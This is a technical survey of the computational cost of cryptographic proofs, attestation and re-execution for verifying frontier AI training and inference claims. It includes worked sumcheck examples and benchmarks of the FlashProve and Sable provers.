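# The computational cost of verifying the training and inference of frontier AI models

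## What is verified and how its cost is counted

Verifying an AI computation means checking, from outside the organization that ran it, that it was done as claimed. A claim about training might state which data a developer used and how much computing power. A claim about inference, the everyday use of a finished model, might state that the model a company advertises, and not a cheaper one, produced the answer a customer received. The party that ran the computation is the Prover, and the party that checks the claim, such as a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a rival government, is the Verifier. Producing evidence takes time, memory, storage and bandwidth on top of the original work, which for a large model can already occupy thousands of processors for months.

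*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for a Verifier: confirming that declared computation was what the Prover said it was, and confirming that no undeclared computation took place. Proofs, attestations and repeat runs serve the first task, but they cannot expose an undeclared data center.

### Training and inference

A language model is a long series of calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the weights over many steps, each with three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token, and a formula called the loss measures the errors. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first to compute the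 gradient, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The optimizer update then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving that fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) was done correctly, has to cover all three phases because a Prover who cheats in any of them ends up with different weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass. The server processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves language-model inference on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most AI work). Solberg's ordinary server for a 32-billion-parameter model processed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens in 1.30 seconds, then took 37.4 milliseconds for each generated token, more than a hundred times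 as long as for a prompt token. The arithmetic per token is nearly the same, but generation is slower because the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Serving many requests with each fetch therefore raises throughput. With a similar model, the server generated 26.6 tokens per second for one request and 412 in total for 32 requests served together.

Matrix multiplication dominates the computation in both training and inference. Inside a layer, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and there are billions of weights. The other steps, such as softmax (which turns raw scores into proportions) and normalization (which rescales a list of numbers), take only a few operations for each number they process. *LIMINAL* (2025), a performance model for language-model serving, gives formulas for both the matrix operations and these other steps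 in Meta's Llama 3 family. For the largest Llama 3 model and texts of 8,192 tokens, the formulas give about 7 billion matrix operations per token in each layer, while roughly 1.1 million numbers go through softmax or normalization. Even if each of those numbers took ten operations, softmax and normalization would add less than 0.2 percent to the total.

The standard approximation is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter and token. The backward pass takes four, because it needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, applies this approximation to more than a dozen open models.

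### A reference run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful reference point because Meta published the details of its training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In the main configuration, each GPU sustained about 400 trillion useful operations per second, 41 percent of its peak rate.

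The 6ND rule implies a run of about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 16 million tokens per batch, that is nearly a million steps, each taking about six seconds. The run therefore takes about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on the full cluster without interruptions.

Newer runs are hard to compare with this one. The list of open models in *ÜberWeb* leans towards small ones, and the model that took the most computation, Qwen3-8B, used 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the Llama figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter and token counts for their recent flagship models, so outsiders cannot apply the rule to them. Their largest runs very probably exceed Llama's, but the factor can only be guessed.

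### Three routes to evidence

A cryptographic proof is data that the Prover computes from the run and that the Verifier can check with far less work than the run took. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, prefer such proofs because the guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions rather than on trust in a chip maker, and because anyone can check them. The Verifier still has to trust that the statement proved is the one that matters. Xia and colleagues point out that a Prover could keep a model's architecture and size but choose weights that effectively reduce it to a much smaller model, and the proof would still pass.

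In attestation, a chip with a secret key signs a statement about the code and configuration it is running, and a protected mode keeps the machine's owner from interfering. Such a mode is generally called a trusted execution environment, and NVIDIA calls its version Confidential Computing. The Verifier must trust the manufacturer, the design of the protected mode and the secrecy of the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against governments that try to cheat. Baker and colleagues add that one side may distrust the suppliers, and that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

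Re-execution, the most conventional method, means repeating part of the computation and comparing the result with the record. It needs no new mathematics or special chips, but it does require someone to hold the weights and data. Scher and Thiergart therefore envisage a data center that all parties trust not to leak them, which they call "a tall order". The comparison also assumes that an honest repeat gives matching numbers, which floating-point arithmetic on GPUs does not guarantee. If the Verifier repeats only a sample, that sample must be enough to reveal cheating. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

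### The vocabulary of proofs

All three routes rely on commitments. A commitment is a short string that fixes a large piece of data, such as a model's weights. The Prover cannot change the data later but can open chosen parts, which means revealing them and proving that they match the commitment. The usual construction uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The Prover hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues up the tree until one string remains. This string, called the Merkle root, is the commitment. To open one entry out of a billion, the Prover sends the entry and about thirty hashes, which take less than a kilobyte. A commitment does not show how the data was produced, so the committed weights may still come from a dishonest run.

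Proofs work in a finite field, for instance the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps round at p. Field arithmetic has no rounding, so two honest parties always get the same result. However, the model must first be converted to whole numbers, and an equation that is false for ordinary integers may hold after wrapping round. Solberg's system uses a prime of about two billion, so Solberg has to bound every quantity in the model tightly enough that none can wrap round.

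Soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes the check. It is tiny for proofs because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false answer passes a check at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. *VeriLoRA* bounds its error by m·d/|F| + C/|F| + ε. Here m is the number of rounds in the sumcheck protocol (which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point), d is the highest degree, |F| is the size of the field, C is the number of values the proof looks up in tables, and ε is the chance of breaking the commitment. The field has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so with forty rounds of degree 3 and a trillion lookups, the first two terms total about 2⁻²¹⁴. Solberg reports 2⁻¹⁰³, which is also negligible. By contrast, a Verifier who repeats one training step in a hundred misses a single falsified step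 99 times out of 100.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the Prover can keep the weights secret. Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a Prover with closed weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

### Reading an overhead ratio

The overhead ratio is the cost of the evidence divided by the cost of the computation it covers. Ranking systems by this ratio could mislead. Xia and colleagues collected the published costs of nine systems and warn that those costs are "not directly comparable".

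Verification can take computing time on the training cluster, on other machines, or on the verifier's hardware. A 5 percent slowdown of the Llama run would occupy 16,384 GPUs for more than three extra days and delay the model by the same amount. Using the same 1.3 million GPU-hours afterwards on other machines would not delay the model. A proof of the entire run at a ratio of 50 would need 1.3 billion GPU-hours, or nine years on the full cluster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a verifier using FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving inference, needs about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads to check the proof of one 1,024-token request.

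The baseline in the denominator matters just as much. Solberg gives a ratio of 50 for a 4,096-token request against Solberg's own server, and about 90 against SGLang, a widely used serving program, running the model in 8-bit numbers. With another model the ratio falls to 17, because the server generates that model's tokens unusually slowly. Against prompt processing alone, the ratio is 41. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's ratio is about 72 per GPU against an optimized server on eight H100s, and 94 at the heaviest load. Claimed speed-ups also depend on the baseline. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes layer-by-layer proofs, notes that published GPU gains on one central operation are usually measured against a single processor thread.

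The baseline time behind an overhead ratio is sometimes implausible. Xia and colleagues write that *VeriLoRA* reports a prover taking about 1,000 times as long as the plain training step, but they measured 5,000 to 11,100 times. At 11,100 times, their 253-second proof implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds. The A100 GPU they used, running at its full rated speed, would need about 90 milliseconds for just the forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, so the step they timed presumably covered only part of the model.

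Proving time per prompt depends on batch size. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival approach to checking inference, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Solberg reports 223 seconds for a batch of 24 such prompts, or 9.3 seconds each. Both figures are correct, and batching accounts for the roughly sixfold difference.

Proofs also differ in what they establish. Solberg's covers every token of a reply, the random choices and the decision to stop, while FlashProve checks a single token by default but hides the weights. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also prove whole replies in *DeepProve*, and criticize earlier systems for handling one token or one component. The number format is also part of what is proved. Solberg's proof is for an integer version of the model, whose top-ranked next token matches that of the 16-bit original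 at 86.3 percent of positions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, while the older prover zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the inference. The faster method replaces cryptographic assumptions with empirical ones about how far the internal values of different models separate, so the two times are for different guarantees.

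A headline figure may also omit work. The proving times in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for training claims, are sums of separate benchmarks for the operations it covers, at a batch size of one. They exclude commitment time, which is reported separately. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's one-off commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and serves about 16 million requests. That time is negligible when averaged over all the requests, but an inspector who wants to check a single answer has to wait the full 39 minutes.

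An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a prover needs 100 seconds of GPU time for one reply.

| Baseline | GPU time per reply | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain script, one request at a time | 2 s | 50 |
| Optimized server, 8-bit numbers, one request at a time | 0.4 s | 250 |
| Same server, many requests at once | 0.02 s | 5,000 |

Each of these rows is accurate, but the last is the relevant one for a commercial provider because it reflects what serving costs. If the provider can also prove replies in batches, and this cuts proving time to 25 seconds each, the overhead falls from 5,000-fold to 1,250-fold. If the Verifier asks for proof of only one reply in 10,000, even the 5,000-fold overhead would add 50% to the provider's total cost.

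### Kinds of evidence

Operation counts show how a method's computation grows with model size, but they leave out memory traffic, which often determines the running time. Benchmarks measure the running time directly, but only for one program on one machine at one model size. The largest model Solberg timed has about a twelfth of Llama's 405 billion parameters, so the timings would not reveal problems that appear only between those sizes. Profiling measures how much of the running time each part of a program takes, which is the most that speeding up that part could save.

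Reproducibility experiments can determine whether two runs match on the hardware tested. A single mismatch refutes the claim that runs are reproducible, but a match on eight GPUs doesn't show that runs on 16,384 GPUs would match. Tests of sampling and statistical checks measure error rates only for the forms of cheating the researchers tried. Cost estimates for designs on paper add up the costs of the components, so they are only as reliable as the estimate for the least tested component. How much verification cost states could accept under an agreement is a political and financial judgment that benchmarks can't settle.

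## What theory says proving a large model should cost

Matrix products make up nearly all of a model's arithmetic, so in theory the work needed for a proof depends first on how much work it takes to check a product C = AB. Repeating the multiplication takes n³ multiply-adds for n × n matrices. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that needs only about 3n². The Verifier picks a random vector x, computes Bx and then A(Bx), and compares the result with Cx. Thaler (2013) notes in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* that the Prover does no extra work beyond handing over C.

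If some entry of C is wrong, then C − AB has a row that is not all zeros, and the check passes only if that row multiplied by x gives zero. The row has at least one nonzero entry, and once the other coordinates of x are fixed, exactly one value of the coordinate that multiplies this entry makes the product zero. In a field with q elements, the error probability is therefore at most 1/q, which is less than one in 10¹⁸ for q near 2⁶¹.

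This argument needs exact arithmetic. In floating point, A(Bx) and Cx differ in their last digits even when the Prover is honest, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues observe in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025) that GPU programmers typically cannot control that order, so the same program can give different results when run twice on the same hardware. The Verifier therefore has to accept any difference below some tolerance, which lets a Prover hide errors smaller than that.

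Freivalds' check also requires the Verifier to hold all three matrices. For a language model, these are the weights and the inputs and outputs of every layer, which make up most of the data the Verifier wanted to avoid handling. Sumcheck removes this requirement.

### Sumcheck, round by round

Sumcheck, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, proves that a polynomial g, summed over every setting of v bits, gives a claimed total. For example, it can prove that the dot product of a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (5, 6, 7, 8) is 70. Two bits, x and y, number the four positions in each list. Each list then has a multilinear extension, which is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that matches the list's entries at those positions. Here the extensions are a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y and b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y. The protocol relies on the fact that both can also be evaluated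 when x and y are not bits.

In round one the Prover leaves x free, sums over y, and sends p₁(x) = 8x² + 28x + 17. The Verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70 and draws a random value for x, say 3. Since p₁(3) = 173, the Prover must now show that the sum over y at x = 3 is 173. In round two the Prover fixes x = 3 and sends p₂(y) = y² + 18y + 77. The Verifier checks that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173 and draws y = 2, which gives p₂(2) = 117. No sum is left, so the Verifier computes a(3, 2) = 9 and b(3, 2) = 13, multiplies them, gets 117 and accepts.

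A Prover who claims 71 cannot send the true p₁, because its two values add up to 70. Any other quadratic almost certainly differs from p₁ at the Verifier's random point, so the Prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. This continues until the Verifier checks the last claim directly. With v rounds and polynomials of degree d, the probability that the Verifier accepts a false claim is at most vd/|F|, which is the first term of *VeriLoRA*'s bound.

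The Prover uses each challenge r to halve the tables, replacing every pair of entries u and w with the single entry u + r(w − u). The second round therefore takes half as much computation as the first, the third takes a quarter, and all the rounds together take about twice as much as the first.

### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

An n × n product consists of n² dot products, and proving them one at a time would save nothing. Thaler instead extends the whole matrices to polynomials, with the bits of the row and column numbers as variables. The identity

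C(r₁, r₂) = Σₖ A(r₁, k) · B(k, r₂)

then holds at every point, including points that are not real row or column numbers. Each of r₁ and r₂ is a list of log₂ n field elements. After receiving C, the Verifier draws r₁ and r₂ at random and evaluates C there, and one sumcheck over k settles the right-hand side.

A wrong C agrees with the true product at a random point with probability at most 2 log₂ n / q. The sumcheck has log₂ n rounds of degree 2, which adds the same amount to the bound on the chance of accepting a wrong C. For n = 16,384 and q = 2⁶¹ − 1, that chance is at most 56/q, or about 2⁻⁵⁵.

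The Prover's main job is to fold A at r₁ and B at r₂. Each fold takes about n² multiplications and leaves a list of length n. The sumcheck over the two lists takes very little computation. For n = 16,384, the width of the layers in Llama 3.1 405B, the product takes 4.4 × 10¹² multiply-adds and the folding takes 5.4 × 10⁸, or one extra operation for every 8,192. At the same ratio, proving the 26-million-GPU-hour Llama run would take about 3,200 GPU-hours.

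Thaler timed the protocol on a single processor thread. For n = 2,048, multiplying the matrices in field arithmetic took 73.65 seconds. The proof took another 0.13 seconds, or 0.18 percent of the multiplication time, about twice the share expected from the operation count. Multiplying the same matrices as ordinary 64-bit integers took only 18.23 seconds, so field arithmetic added about 55 seconds, over 400 times as long as the proof took.

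### When few tokens share the weights

Inside a model, A holds the activations (the numbers passing between layers), with one row per token, and B holds the weights. With m tokens and n × n weights, the product takes mn² multiply-adds and the folding mn + n², so the proof adds a fraction 1/n + 1/m. For n = 16,384:

| Tokens sharing the weights | Multiply-adds in the product | Extra for the proof | Extra as a share |
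|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 0.012% |
| 4,096 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 0.03% |
| 32 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 100% |

The advantage disappears with one token, because folding the weights takes as much computation as using them. In training, with a batch of m = 16 million tokens, 1/m is negligible.

A server generates a reply one token at a time, but once the reply is complete, every token is known, and the Prover can reproduce the computation at every position in a single pass over the prompt and reply. Solberg proves replies this way. The bottom row applies only if a customer wants a separate proof with each token as it appears.

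### From one product to a whole model

At the end of Thaler's protocol, the Verifier needs one value of A and one value of B. In a network, B is a weight matrix and A is usually the output of the layer below, which the Verifier has never seen. The GKR protocol (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) handles this by treating the needed value of A as a new claim about the lower layer. Another sumcheck reduces that claim to one about the layer below it, and so on down to the input, which the Verifier has. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies GKR to a transformer with mostly polynomial layers, and its Verifier never repeats a matrix product.

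Chained sumchecks require much less communication than Freivalds' check. Thaler's example is raising an n × n matrix to the power 2ᵏ by squaring it k times. With Freivalds' check, the Prover has to send every intermediate matrix, about kn² numbers. With chained sumchecks, the Prover sends only the final matrix and a number of field elements proportional to k log n.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the proof for each transformer layer reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and one about its weights. The auditor checks that each layer's input claim is the output claim for the layer below, because otherwise a Prover could submit valid proofs of unrelated layers. Some values are used in two places, as in residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This produces two claims about the same table of values at different points, which a further step merges into one.

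GKR also handles arbitrary arithmetic circuits, but the general method needs much more time and memory than the one for matrices. When Thaler treated a 512 × 512 matrix product as a general circuit, the Prover took 37.85 seconds, while evaluating the circuit took 6.07. The Prover also has to store a value for every gate, so its memory use grows as n³ for an n × n product. Thaler expected memory to limit provers long before running time did.

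So far the Verifier has drawn the challenges live. Most deployed proofs replace the draws with a hash of everything the Prover has sent up to that point, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform, so that anyone can check the proof later. A cheating Prover can then try different messages in private until the hash gives a challenge that lets a false proof pass. An error of 2⁻⁵⁵, which is ample with a live Verifier, is therefore weak against a Prover who can compute 2⁵⁵ hashes.

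### Softmax, activations and rounding

Sumcheck works on polynomials of low degree, but several steps in a transformer are not low-degree polynomials. Softmax needs exponentials, and normalization needs inverse square roots. Rounding may be the biggest problem because it occurs throughout the model. In an integer model, a dot product of 8-bit numbers can grow to 29 bits, and the model has to round it back to 8 bits for the next matrix product.

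Lookup arguments cover these steps. Both parties agree on a table of every valid input and output, and the Prover shows that each pair used in the computation appears in it. In LogUp, the version Solberg uses, this becomes an identity between fractions. Suppose the table holds 3, 4 and 5 and the Prover looks up 3, 3 and 5. Then

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 5).

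The Prover commits to the counts 2, 0 and 1, and the Verifier tests the identity at a random Z. If the forbidden value 7 appeared, it would add 1/(Z − 7) to the left side, which no choice of counts on the right could match. For a table of pairs, each input x and output y is first combined into one number, x + βy, where β is random. The Prover then adds the fractions two at a time up a tree and uses GKR to prove the additions.

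The identity can miss forbidden lookups when the field is small. If a Prover looks up the forbidden value exactly p times, those lookups contribute p/(Z − 7), which is zero modulo p. This is a practical concern because a 16,384-token sequence in Solberg's 32-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, while p is about 2 × 10⁹. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰ and gives each chunk its own counts.

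To prove that a number was rounded correctly, the Prover supplies the rounded value y and the remainder r, proves that the original number equals 2ᵏ·y + r, and uses a lookup to show that r lies in the allowed range. Attention needs especially many lookups relative to its arithmetic, because each score between two tokens comes from a dot product of only 128 terms in Solberg's model but needs its own exponential. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

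One alternative is to change the model. Liang and colleagues start from a design that replaces softmax and activation functions with polynomials and moves the remaining awkward factors into a table of corrections. This shrinks the proof, but the proof shows only that the polynomial part ran correctly with the corrections it was given, not that the corrections were right.

### Opening the weights and activations

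The chain of sumchecks ends in claims of the form "the extension of this weight matrix has value c at this random point". A polynomial commitment lets the Prover prove the extension's value at any point against a short fingerprint of the matrix. A Merkle tree over the raw weights doesn't help, because every weight contributes to the value and the Prover would have to open the whole tree.

One family of polynomial commitment schemes uses elliptic curves. In the version that Liang and colleagues implement, the commitment is a weighted sum of curve points, and an opening includes one point for each variable of the polynomial. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix has 2²⁸ entries, so its polynomial has 28 variables and an opening takes 1,376 bytes. The public parameters are much larger, at 2²⁹ curve points, or about 26 gigabytes. Whoever generates them must erase the secret numbers used to do so, because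 anyone who kept those numbers could forge openings.

Hash-based schemes have no such secret. The Prover encodes the data with an error-correcting code, which doubles its length in Solberg's system, and builds a Merkle tree over the result. The Prover then folds the data at the chosen point, much as in sumcheck, and the Verifier checks the folding at random positions. The code spreads any false entry over so many positions that a modest sample finds it. However, the proofs are longer, at over 100 megabytes in Solberg's system.

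A finished model's weights need only one commitment, as *zkLLMPoT* notes, while activations need a new one for every audit. A proof of training can't reuse a weight commitment this way, because the weights change at every step.

If every layer were polynomial, the Prover would not have to commit to activations, because GKR can reduce a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input. But the output of a rounding or lookup is not a low-degree polynomial of its input, so the Prover must supply it as new data and commit to it, along with remainders and lookup counts. This is why the witness (all the intermediate values the Prover must account for) is so large. For the 16,384-token sequence, Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ committed values, roughly 18 times the model's parameter count.

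Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that needed 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and prove one value. One matrix in the worked example has the same number of entries. Scaling up Thaler's 0.13 seconds suggests that the sumcheck on that matrix would take about 8 seconds. The machines differ, but the commitment clearly takes longer than the sumcheck.

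### From a fraction of a percent to a factor of fifty

The operation count for matrix products put the overhead at about 0.01%, but working provers take tens or thousands of times as long as the model takes to run. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to field arithmetic, the size of the witness, committing to the whole witness, and moving so much data. The per-unit figures in a cost model that Solberg built before writing the prover show how much of the gap the first three can explain.

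Solberg put the time for one lookup on an H100 at 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and the time to commit to one value, with the code used in the final system, at about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Each H100 in Meta's Llama run sustained about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second, because almost all of them ran on its tensor cores, the circuits built for low-precision matrix products. At that rate, an H100 does about 30,000 multiply-adds in the time one lookup takes, and about 47,000 in the time it takes to commit to one value.

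Now take 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Work | Number | Time on an H100 at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds with the weights | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 s |
| Lookups | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 16 s |
| Committed intermediate values | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ | 19 s |

Although there is only one lookup for about every 1,200 multiply-adds, the lookups and commitments take about fifty times as long as the matrix products. This estimate is rough because it omits attention's own products and some savings in the prover, but it explains most of the gap without assuming any inefficiency in the software. It also suggests that removing half the roundings would make proving much faster, while speeding up the matrix sumcheck would barely help.

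### Large fields, small fields and wrapping round

The amount of computation per operation depends heavily on the field. Elliptic-curve commitments generally need a prime of about 256 bits. On hardware with 32-bit words, a 256-bit number fills eight words, and multiplying two such numbers by the textbook method takes 64 word multiplications, not counting reduction modulo the prime. The advantage of such a large field is that it can hold any value that occurs in a transformer with many bits to spare.

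Arithmetic on the witness is much faster with a 31-bit prime, because it fits in one word. But a 31-bit field is too small for the random challenges. With a 31-bit q, the error of 56/q for the worked product would be about one in 38 million, so a Prover could get a false claim accepted by retrying. Solberg therefore keeps the data in the small field and draws the challenges from extensions of it with about 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ elements, where each element consists of four or eight small numbers, respectively. Multiplication is slower in the extensions, so provers try to do as much as possible before the first challenge enters.

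The other difficulty with the small field is that numbers wrap around when they reach the prime, which is 2,130,706,433 in Solberg. A dot product with 2¹⁵ terms can reach 2²⁹, and the denominator of a softmax over a million tokens can reach 2³⁰, so both barely fit. Suppose a rounding step divides 1,000 by 256 and drops the remainder. The correct answer is 3 with remainder 232. A dishonest Prover could answer 8,323,075 with remainder 233, because 256 × 8,323,075 + 233 equals 1,000 plus the prime, which is 1,000 modulo the prime. The equation therefore holds modulo the prime, the remainder is in range, and the false answer fits within the 24 bits that Solberg allows for activations.

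A tighter limit on the answer prevents this. A single missing limit anywhere in the system could let a false computation pass, however small the protocol's soundness error. According to Solberg, FlashProve uses a 64-bit field. This leaves far more headroom but slows multiplication on 32-bit hardware.

### Sumcheck for approximate computations

All of this assumes that the model has been converted to integers. Bitan and colleagues try to remove that requirement by changing sumcheck. Their protocol proves that a sum is approximately equal to the claimed total, and both parties may compute with rounded real or complex numbers. In each round, their Verifier accepts a difference up to a tolerance instead of requiring equality. The tolerance starts at δ and, for sums over bits, halves from round to round. The protocol convinces the Verifier that the original claim was within some larger distance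 Δ of the true sum.

The soundness error is at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where S is the set of possible challenges and c is roughly 2d over the complex numbers and 3d over the reals. The term vd/|S| comes from ordinary sumcheck. The other term is there because cheating can now succeed by degrees. In a finite field, a false claim either survives a round or vanishes by luck. With real numbers, a Prover can shrink a large error a little in every round until it slips under the tolerance.

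Controlling this requires high precision. For a dot product of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries, Δ must exceed δ by a factor of 2¹¹¹ to reduce the error to one half, and by a factor of 2²²⁷ to reduce it to 2⁻³⁰. Bitan and colleagues point out that 111 bits fit into two extra 64-bit words and that the Prover avoids encoding the original computation in a field, which is a fair argument against provers that use 256-bit arithmetic. But bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, has 8 significant bits, so tensor cores could not perform these steps directly.

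The protocol also does not yet extend to a whole model. Chaining layers by GKR requires a guarantee that if two tables nearly agree at a random point, they nearly agree everywhere. Exact polynomials give such a guarantee, but Bitan and colleagues explain that no useful approximate version exists for polynomials in many variables, because such a polynomial can be tiny over most of its domain and large elsewhere. Thaler's opening step, which tests a whole matrix at one random point, seems to run into the same obstacle. The protocol also lacks polynomial commitments that tolerate approximation, and nobody has implemented it to measure its speed.

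Replacing the live Verifier with a hash is also harder, because the Prover could then retry each round in private. For the same dot product at 227 bits, their bound on the chance of cheating undetected in a single round is about 0.15, and they describe a cheating strategy that comes close to such bounds. A Prover who could retry would therefore need only a handful of attempts per round.

Even a complete version would leave open what "approximately correct" permits. If the Prover can choose the direction of every small error, the errors may add up across layers instead of cancelling. Someone would have to bound their combined effect for each model, and in a language model a small shift can change which token ranks first.

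### What operation counts leave out

Solberg's cost model is an unusually good test of counting because Solberg made it before the prover existed and later compared the two. Its count of committed values was within 5 percent of the finished system's, but its predicted times were much too low. For one 4,096-token sequence, it predicted 37.7 seconds, with a range of 29 to 44, and the prover took 92.5. For a 16,384-token sequence, it predicted 254 seconds and the prover took 398. The model's stated accuracy was only to within a factor of two, and the error for the shorter sequence was larger than that.

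So the operation counts were right, but the time per operation was wrong by a factor that changed with the length of the text. A count treats every operation of one kind as taking the same time, but a GPU handles millions of table entries at once in the early rounds of a sumcheck and only a few in the last ones, where it mostly waits for the next challenge. A count also leaves out whether the witness fits in memory and how long it takes to recompute when it doesn't. For a training run on thousands of GPUs, it would also omit the traffic between them.

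## Measured costs of proving inference

ZKML (2024), an early tool for proving machine-learning inference, translated a model into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM (2024) used sumcheck for the matrix products, a lookup argument for the other steps and a separate protocol for attention. According to Solberg, it proved each inference in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. zkGPT (2025) proves inference for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Both zkLLM and zkGPT approximate softmax and similar functions, and neither defines an exact integer model that a server could run. The computation they prove can therefore differ slightly from the one that produced the customer's answer.

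As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) cited zkLLM for the claim that proofs take thousands of times as long as plain inference. By November, FlashProve and Solberg's system, Sable, had reduced this to less than 100 times as long for much larger models.

### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights Meta has published. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them. Solberg counts 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion. The team used a third party's release with the weights compressed to 4 bits.

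The provider first publishes a 6.5 MB commitment to the weights. Each 1,024-token request then gets its own proof of about 18.8 MB. On one H100 with 24 CPU cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second when it works on 24 requests together. The H100's 80 GB cannot hold the whole model, so the prover passes the weights through the GPU in layer-sized segments. It also needs about 290 GB of system memory according to Help Net Security, or about 260 GB according to Solberg.

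Checking a proof on one processor thread takes 21 seconds, only 4 seconds more than on 24 threads. An auditor with many proofs would therefore do better to check a separate proof on each thread. If memory permits, a 24-thread machine could then check 24 proofs in little more than 21 seconds.

Help Net Security's ratios of 72 and 94 are relative to vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick in 8-bit floating point. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the comparison is with prompt processing. Generated tokens usually take longer to serve than prompt tokens, so the ratio is probably lower for requests with long replies.

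The team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The Lean proofs show that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false claims except with negligible probability, and hides the weights. They also cover a slow verifier written in Lean, but not the prover or the fast C++ verifier that customers would use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. That caution is reasonable, because tests with honest proofs would never reveal a missing limit on a number.

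### Sable

Solberg measured Sable on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, using three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main one, Qwen2.5-32B, is dense, meaning every token uses all the weights. A sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds to prove, or 44 tokens per second. Four such sequences together took 253 seconds, or 65 tokens per second.

One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, 145 seconds more than the four shorter sequences with the same total number of tokens. The difference comes from attention, because the long sequence has about four times as many pairs of tokens as the four short ones combined. If attention took *a* seconds for the short sequences, it took 4*a* for the long one, so 3*a* = 145 and attention accounts for about 193 of the 398 seconds. This agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half of the work at that length.

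The intermediate values for the long sequence would fill about 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable therefore processes the model one layer at a time, keeping only that layer's values and recomputing any others it needs again. This keeps ordinary memory use to at most 188 GB.

A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB, and the verifier checks it in 19 seconds on one CPU core. Across all three models, proofs range from 106 to 477 MiB and take 19 to 56 seconds to check. Per token, the Qwen2.5-32B proof is nearly twice as large as FlashProve's. Solberg estimates that GPU rental for the Qwen2.5-32B proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving four sequences together would reduce this to about $11 per million.

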